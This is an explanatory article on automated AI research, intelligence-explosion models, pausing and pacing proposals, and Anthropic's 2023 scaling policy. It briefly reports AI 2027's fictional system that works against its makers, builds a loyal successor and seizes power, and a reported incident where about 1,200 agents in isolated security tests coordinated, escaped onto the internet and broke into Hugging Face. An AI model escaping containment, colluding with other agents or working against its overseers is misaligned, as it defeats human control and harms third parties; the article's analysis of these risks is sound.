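# Automating AI research and keeping the option to slow or pause AI development

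## What automating AI research means, and what slowing or pausing would mean

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which includes writing code, running experiments and, eventually, choosing which experiments to run. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, but it remained theoretical for decades. It became common practice in the 2020s, as AI companies began using their existing models for programming and then for parts of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

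If AI keeps taking on a larger share of AI research, each generation of AI may arrive sooner than the last. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which automated research compresses years of progress into months or less. Others expect bottlenecks to limit the speedup. Because of this prospect, a number of people, including some who run AI companies, believe the world should be able to slow AI development or stop it for a while. People also disagree about whether one company should stop by itself. People on all sides use "self-improvement" and "pause" to mean quite different things, so this section begins with what AI research involves.

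### From an idea to a training run

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable built so far. To make a new model, it first gathers a vast amount of text, code and images. In pretraining, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, repeatedly predicts the next fragment of this material, and a training algorithm adjusts the values to improve the predictions. Pretraining runs on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on worked examples and on tasks with rewards for success, until it works as an assistant or as an agent, which is a system that carries out long jobs by itself. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it.

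Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

Suppose, to take a typical case, that a researcher's hypothesis is that many of the web pages in the training data are worthless boilerplate, and that a model could learn as much with less computing power without them. AI systems can also propose many such ideas, so the scarcer contribution is choosing which one to spend computing power on, and a person usually still does that. The next step is to build a filter, a program that scores each page and discards the low scorers. An AI system can do nearly all of this step. It writes the program and may also grade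 a sample of pages for the filter to learn from.

In the experiment, the researcher trains two small models with the same amount of compute, one on filtered pages and one on unfiltered pages, and compares them on the same tests. An agent can start both runs, fix any crashes and chart the results. It then repeats the comparison with larger models, since an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

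Someone then has to interpret the results. The filtered model may have scored higher only because the filter happened to keep pages that resemble the test questions. Noticing this takes research taste, which is judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in it for now. If the gain holds up when checked, senior staff decide whether to use the filter in the full training run, where a mistake could waste months of chip time. Engineers and agents then monitor the run together.

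A successful idea of this kind yields a "compute multiplier". Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the term in a video for investors that Simon Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a 4x multiplier cuts that to 25, or lets the same 100 units produce a model that would otherwise have taken 400. Successive multipliers multiply together, so a further 2x discovery would let the 100 units do the work of 800.

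Until 2023, people at Anthropic did all of these steps themselves. Then they began copying short snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. In April 2026 the company published a project in which agents did almost all the steps of research into whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The web-page filter might have the same problem, because it too relies on a finding from small experiments holding at full size.

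### The range of recursive self-improvement

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which AI helps with its own research and development, this produces better AI, and the better AI helps more. If an AI system writes a filter that improves the next model, and that model writes a better filter, that is already a small loop. In the paper's definition, "self" means only that the process feeds back on itself, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through people, agents, automated tests and data centres. It also cautions that a rising AI share of the work does not by itself show that one round of gains is feeding the next.

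Recursive self-improvement is therefore a matter of degree. At the low end, an AI writes a data filter. With more automation, agents run experiments that people chose, and then choose experiments themselves for people to approve. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human involvement. ABC News found that companies define the term differently. Some count any AI feedback on model improvement, while others reserve it for full autonomy. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that recursive self-improvement in the loose sense has been going on for years, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. How much an announcement that it has "begun" matters therefore depends on the definition.

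The upper part of the range is hard to define. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so after one prompt, without further help, but the model it produced was far weaker than the system itself. So AI can already build an AI, but building one better than itself is the hard part. Conitzer also asks what to call a process in which people only supply the hardware and approve each step, while AI does everything else. That approval may be a weak check. Conitzer compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and doubts that the judge will often overrule the program. A person asked to overrule a superhuman system's advice about an even more capable one would be in a worse position.

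Thirty-five researchers in China, including some at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed dividing the range into five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which appeared on 10 September 2026. Their interest in self-improvement was partly a response to the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The middle column below follows the description of the levels in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), and the right-hand column applies each level to the imaginary filter.

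| Level | What AI does | In the case of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Writes the filter that a researcher described |
| 2 | Diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them | Traces poor chemistry answers to a filter that discards pages full of formulas, and repairs it |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next | Selects the training material as a whole |
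| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after deployment | Goes on selecting new material while customers use the model |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | Replaces filters and small trials with another way of finding improvements |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this ladder, 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. The Level 5 figure reflects what those papers are about, not whether anyone has a system that keeps improving its successors. Sustained gains across generations remain an open problem.

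Other surveys divide the range differently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) divides it by four kinds of improvement and by how far the loop has closed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) uses seven milestones and separates improvement on a single task from improvement that lasts.

Even at Level 5 of the Chinese scheme, people can set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. The scheme measures who controls the process but not its speed, which matters at least as much for oversight. A company could stay at Level 1, with agents carrying out human designs, and still work too fast for its safety reviewers to keep up. The developers' safety policies come closer to measuring speed. OpenAI's most serious threshold is fully automated AI research and development, and one sign of it would be sustained generational improvements in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took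 in 2024. Google DeepMind asks whether AI could fully automate a team working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's test is whether AI could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or sharply accelerate development, though the company says it has found this test hard to apply.

### Training, internal use, release and compute

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to choose what to restrict. The options are the large training runs that produce more capable models, developers' internal use of finished models for research, public release, and growth in compute. Public release is the most visible of the four. A government could limit growth in compute by restricting new chips and data centres.

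Holding back a model's release does little by itself to slow automated research. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March but is not allowed to release it until September. Inside the company, thousands of copies of the model write code, run experiments and find compute multipliers, and by September they have helped to train a successor. The research may even go faster than if the model had been released, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments.

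The gap between internal use and release already exists, though it is usually shorter. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

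Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, proposed the reverse arrangement in June 2026: the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard does not favour a slowdown and was making a point about companies that say they do. The claim that the frontier would then stand still "by definition" does not follow, since a rival could use the model to overtake the leader, but the proposal does restrict internal use, where the research happens.

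Limits on training and compute also have gaps. If a developer suspends large training runs but keeps experimenting, the multipliers accumulate and the next run makes a bigger jump. If the number of chips stays fixed, a 4x multiplier still lets 100 units of compute do the work of 400. But a compute limit would probably constrain research more as automation advances, because the AI systems doing the research would also need chips. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would depend on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

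A developer can slow one activity without slowing others. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Separately, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

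### Pausing, pacing and keeping the option

A pause is a temporary stop to building more capable models, with a condition for starting again. Without that condition, it would be indistinguishable from a ban. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without requiring a full stop. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are created in a given jurisdiction.

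Pacing AI development can still allow faster progress than today's. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed a public letter in favour of pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. If automation would otherwise make next year's progress five times this year's, holding it to three times would count as pacing in Ball's sense.

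Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on the distinction between slowing and pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of the technology, and a belief that developers can build it safely. Slowing and pausing are harder to separate than this suggests. A 14-day wait completely stops one activity while it lasts, but over a year it only slows that activity. A longer wait that also covered training would be a pause.

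A slowdown or pause can be unilateral, where one developer acts regardless of what its competitors do, or coordinated, where several developers or countries act under agreed conditions. If two companies stop in the same month for their own reasons, they have not coordinated, and either can restart without breaking an agreement with the other.

An option to pause is the standing ability to stop AI development, whether or not anybody uses it. In June Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with the ability to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Creating that option would mean agreeing in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it, who decides, and how each party can check that the others have stopped. People can support these preparations without committing to a date for a pause, and even while opposing one now.

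Understood this way, Anthropic's June position and Amodei's November one fit together fairly well. A coordinated pause can be infeasible today because nobody has built the means for it, which is a reason to start building them. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile, unless it refers to present conditions and the judgment would change after, say, an alarming test result. Opponents can also reasonably worry that once the means to pause exist, governments will be tempted to use them for bad reasons.

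### Pausing alone

People arguing about whether a single developer should pause often fail to separate whether it can pause, whether others can believe its promise to pause, and whether its pausing would help.

Whether a company is able to pause is the easiest question to settle. A company controls its own training runs and can halt them, though investors and customers may make that painful. Anthropic says a single lab could pause immediately.

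A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept despite pressure to break it. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at its most serious threshold until it has defined suitable safeguards, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Such promises are hardest to keep when they apply, because the company then has its most valuable model yet and rivals are close behind. The company may also be the one that decides whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

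Whether it would help for one developer to stop depends mostly on what the others do. Anthropic said in June that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, because it would change who is in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Conitzer similarly treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a two-player game, because the value of holding back depends on what the other player does.

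Whether others believe a developer's promise to stop is a separate question from how much its stopping would help. A developer far behind the leaders might make a binding promise that nobody doubts, yet its stopping would change almost nothing. Stopping could gain time if a leader did it, even without a promise and even if every competitor had expected it to carry on. Credibility affects the benefit when rivals would slow down only if they trusted the leader to stay stopped. In that case, doubts about the promise make the pause less effective, even if the company fully intends to keep it.

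## 1965 to 2026: the argument that automated research would speed itself up

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, but only if it was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. People who repeat the line often drop this proviso, but the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) kept it when quoting the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

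Good's forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on the date. Its weak point is his unstated premise that each improvement is no harder to find than the last. A machine may be able to design a better successor but need ten times as long as the previous improvement took, or achieve only a tenth of the gain.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also shows how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

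Chalmers also noticed that the loop can begin without a machine that surpasses people at everything. It needs only an ability that helps create more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. In 2026, the argument is that an AI system good at writing code and running experiments could start the loop while remaining poor at much else.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the premise quantitative by asking how large the return is when a system invests its thinking in becoming a better thinker. The paper borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, which is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made reactor to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until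 Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. Yudkowsky used the reactor to illustrate how a small difference around a threshold can lead to very different outcomes, not as evidence about AI.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the same idea as a fraction, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. An intelligence explosion requires the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had good measurements of either quantity.

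### The growth model

Economists had an equation for a similar problem. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research drives growth, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with the best available methods. Let R be the research effort. Then:

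growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, the same team improves software at half the previous rate once the software is twice as good.

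While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. Good's unstated premise was therefore stronger than necessary, because progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

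Under full automation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.

| Doubling of AI software | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 24 |
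| Total for a 32-fold gain | 34 months | 60 months | 87 months |

With β at 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, and A would become infinite. That is impossible, so the model must break down before month 41. The equation doesn't show when, and the timing matters because three doublings before that point would multiply software by eight, while thirty would multiply it by a billion.

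An r below 1 does not guarantee slow progress either. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which software is doubling every month when full automation arrives and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

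The fast start is plausible because automation would bring a one-time jump in the research workforce, whatever the value of r afterwards. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's chips could generate per day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks.

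This estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. Forethought points out that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until the systems needed less computation.

### What r might be

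Estimating r for a real field requires knowing how fast its software improved and how fast the effort behind the improvement grew. The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how much each update improves its playing strength and count the tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing power and used the number of tests to measure effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold of 1, but the data do not rule out a value above it.

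Other kinds of software have much less data. Epoch AI studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two families of mathematical problem-solving programs. For each, it had only a single average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field. All four central estimates were above 1. Forethought, which relies on these estimates, lists them as ranging from 1.1 to 3.5, with computer vision at 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). None of the four differs from 1 by a statistically significant margin, and Epoch AI put more weight on chess.

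*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three fields could well be on the slow side of the threshold. Ho and Whitfill stress how poor the measures of effort and progress are.

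Most of these findings rely on much the same data and the same practice of counting authors, so fewer of them are independent than it appears. Counting only computer-vision authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, while counting too widely includes people who contributed nothing. If the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

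It may matter more that the estimates for AI mostly concern the compute needed to train a model. The feedback loop depends most directly on the compute needed to run a finished model, because that determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. A company can use more efficient training to make a more capable model, but no one knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is equivalent to. If a thousand mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, gains in capability count for more than the usual conversion assumes, and the true r is higher.

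There is also a reason to think it is lower. The data come from years in which computing power grew enormously, and some ideas, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale. Attributing the whole gain to researchers therefore overstates their contribution, because part of the gain came from having more chips. With a fixed number of chips, the same researchers might have found much less.

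Chan and colleagues average the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace for training efficiency, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a large acceleration would not need an extreme value of r. But the calculation is a weak guide to timing. The same numbers imply that software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes just before the equation stops making sense. Economists have also tested equations of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year.

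Formal models can also make guesses look firmer than they are. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which presents another model by Davidson and a colleague, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Crude estimates are still useful when there are no better ones. Based on the available estimates, r is perhaps more likely than not to exceed 1 in the simplest version of the model, but that version leaves out the chips that experiments need.

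### Experiments need computing power

In the simple model, research consists entirely of thinking. In practice, AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use the same scarce chips as everything else. Twenty million AI researchers could propose far more data filters and network designs than they would have the chips to test.

If thinking cannot substitute for experiments at all, research effort R depends on whichever is scarcer, which after automation would be experiments. With a fixed number of experiments, R stops growing, the growth rate falls as A^(−β), and progress slows whatever the value of λ. At the other extreme, clever enough researchers learn almost everything they need from a few small experiments, and the simple model still holds.

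The usual reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whether this helps depends on how large an experiment must be to give useful results. Say a company has enough compute for 100 tests a month and its software becomes four times as efficient. If tests on today's small models remain informative, each now needs a quarter of the compute, and the company can run 400. But the gain also applies to the company's largest training run, which now produces a much more powerful model. If tests have to grow in proportion to that model to remain informative, each needs four times the effective size, which cancels the saving, and the company can still run only 100.

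Chan and colleagues, citing an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, report that the limited data are evidence against a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, using regular relationships between performance and training compute, and automated researchers might get better at this. They might also find approaches that need fewer experiments. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and small tests alone may not identify them.

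Epoch AI adds a historical reason for caution. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, as one would expect if new chips make it possible to try new ideas. But developers would presumably keep buying chips after automation, and the assumption of fixed hardware is only meant to isolate the effect of software. A growing stock of chips makes acceleration considerably easier, although the acceleration then depends partly on factories that take years to build.

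Training time is also a constraint. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and in the fastest column of the table the fifth doubling takes three months. After that, a developer would have to improve software faster than it could train a model from scratch. It could keep upgrading one model through post-training, or shorten the runs with more efficient methods, but it is unclear how much either would help.

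### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

The growth model also assumes that AI does all of the research, which is only one of the three scenarios that Anthropic set out in June 2026. Until then, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made a similar point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, and engineers now call the formula Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

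Here p is the share of the original work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work 50 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 1.8. The other 10 remain, so the project takes 11.8 days and the overall speed-up is about 8.5. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

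Once AI is fast, extending it to the remaining tasks speeds up the work much more than making it even faster. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while s stays at 50, the speed-up goes from 8.5 to about 34. The law also shows that the share of work AI does is a poor guide to the overall speed-up. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026. If AI had finished that share instantly and done nothing else, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. AI also assists with much of the remaining 74%, so the true ceiling is higher.

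Amdahl's law, which sceptics sometimes treat as a refutation of the intelligence explosion, rules one out only if p, the share of the work that is automated, stays fixed, and companies have strong reasons to raise p. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that explosive growth remains possible despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. There is no comparable evidence on which tasks will resist automation, or for how long.

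### *AI 2027* and the events since

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story. They considered 2027 the most likely year for its events, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By early 2026 its AI assistants have made its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 it has an AI system that programs better than any person, and it runs 200,000 copies. Progress becomes only about four times as fast, because research involves more than programming. By September a successor surpasses the best human researchers too, and progress is about fifty times as fast, limited mainly by a shortage of compute for experiments. The forecast thus allows for both of the usual objections to an intelligence explosion and still predicts one.

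The story splits in October 2027, after the press learns of evidence that the newest system is working against its makers. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide what to do, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the system designs a successor loyal to itself, gains influence over governments and the economy, and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

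In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read. The government also pools the computing power of other American companies, which preserves the lead. The slowdown lasts months, which is possible because the leader is far enough ahead to lose some time. Superintelligence still arrives soon afterwards, under the control of a small group. The authors did not present this ending as a recommendation.

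In December 2026 the decisive dates were still in the future. The story's account of programming in 2026 was fairly accurate. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was writing more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May, and some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI. The story has no serious breakout in 2026, but OpenAI disclosed one in July. About 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

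Automation of research itself seems to be advancing more slowly than in *AI 2027*, which has AI outperforming the best researchers in September 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this trend continues, AI could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. *AI 2027* has been more accurate about the order of events than about their timing, and its timing error is modest compared with that of Good, who was wrong by decades.

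### What researchers expected, and what some of them now argue

AI researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

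Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described much the same path, from assistants that help with programming to systems that carry out whole research projects, but they disagreed about what comes next. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear route through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Sixteen of the 25 raised some technical doubt about explosive growth.

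The doubts match the objections to the growth model quite closely. Eleven participants named compute as a limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lies in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. One PhD student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas are good.

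Many also expected the acceleration to happen out of public view. According to the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at coding and research increasingly for themselves. In the detailed results, half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants gave competitive advantage and scarce chips as reasons to keep models internal, and the need for revenue, which one startup founder thought other people underrated, as a reason to release them. Participants disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, and almost all preferred measures that would make the work more visible.

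This sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe, because six in seven of those invited did not take part and ten participants came through personal contacts or referrals. One person devised the categories for the answers. The difference between company and university researchers is informative, but it does not show which group is right. Company researchers see unreleased models and have seen earlier doubts proved wrong. They also chose to join organisations that believe in rapid progress and need to impress investors. One academic said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being seen as crackpots.

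By September 2026 that risk had presumably shrunk. Chan's 21 co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper partly restates their earlier case, with wider backing.

They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say this could lead to an intelligence explosion, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Productivity gains so far have been too small to make the acceleration self-sustaining, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They argue for acting now because the stakes are high and time is short, and their case would hold even if an explosion were fairly unlikely.

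The danger they describe comes largely from unequal speeds. AI might accelerate the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Oversight could fall behind in the same way. As people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and a system with hidden aims could pass those aims to its successors. A government or company with a small lead might turn it into an overwhelming one. The authors concede that AI might also accelerate safety research, and that it might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave more time.

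They recommend that governments prepare ways to pace automated research, including options to pause particular workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could use a badly designed power of this kind to hold back every company except a favourite. Their most immediate request is for information on how each developer divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers. A better estimate of r would require these figures, which only the developers have at present.

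## 2023 to February 2026: Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

The best-known call for a pause came before AI systems did much AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. If the companies could not arrange the pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so people to sign, and the total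 eventually passed 31,000.

No pause followed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the main reason within days (Mollman, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, 2023). When an interviewer asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

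The signatories gave Pichai little reason to think that others would stop. Their letter asked for a verifiable pause but gave no method for verifying it, and no way to tell before training a system whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. Two of the letter's most prominent backers did not expect a pause either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, according to *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Musk doubted that anyone would agree to pause, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

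The letter did fairly well by Tegmark's measure. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, at a time when the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies and Britain organised the first summit on frontier AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming people then, so it is hard to estimate how much the letter contributed. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

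### The promise of September 2023

As the six months ended, Anthropic adopted a pause that depended on a condition instead of a date. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), effective 19 September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). Each level matched a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could begin to copy itself and survive without human help.

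Under the policy, Anthropic could train an ASL-3 model only if its security was good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model and states could steal it only at significant expense. Nobody inside or outside the company could use the model until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips, so a fourfold gain from training methods alone would trigger new tests. The company also tried to design the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, a model would narrowly avoid the warning at 99 units and be tested again at 396, still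 well short of 600.

If a test gave a warning, training could continue only if the safeguards were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, the company would improve its tests. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next safety level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights (the learned values that make up a trained network) and consider deleting them. Anthropic made the general promise in bold on the policy's second page. It would "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the use of new ones, or both, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

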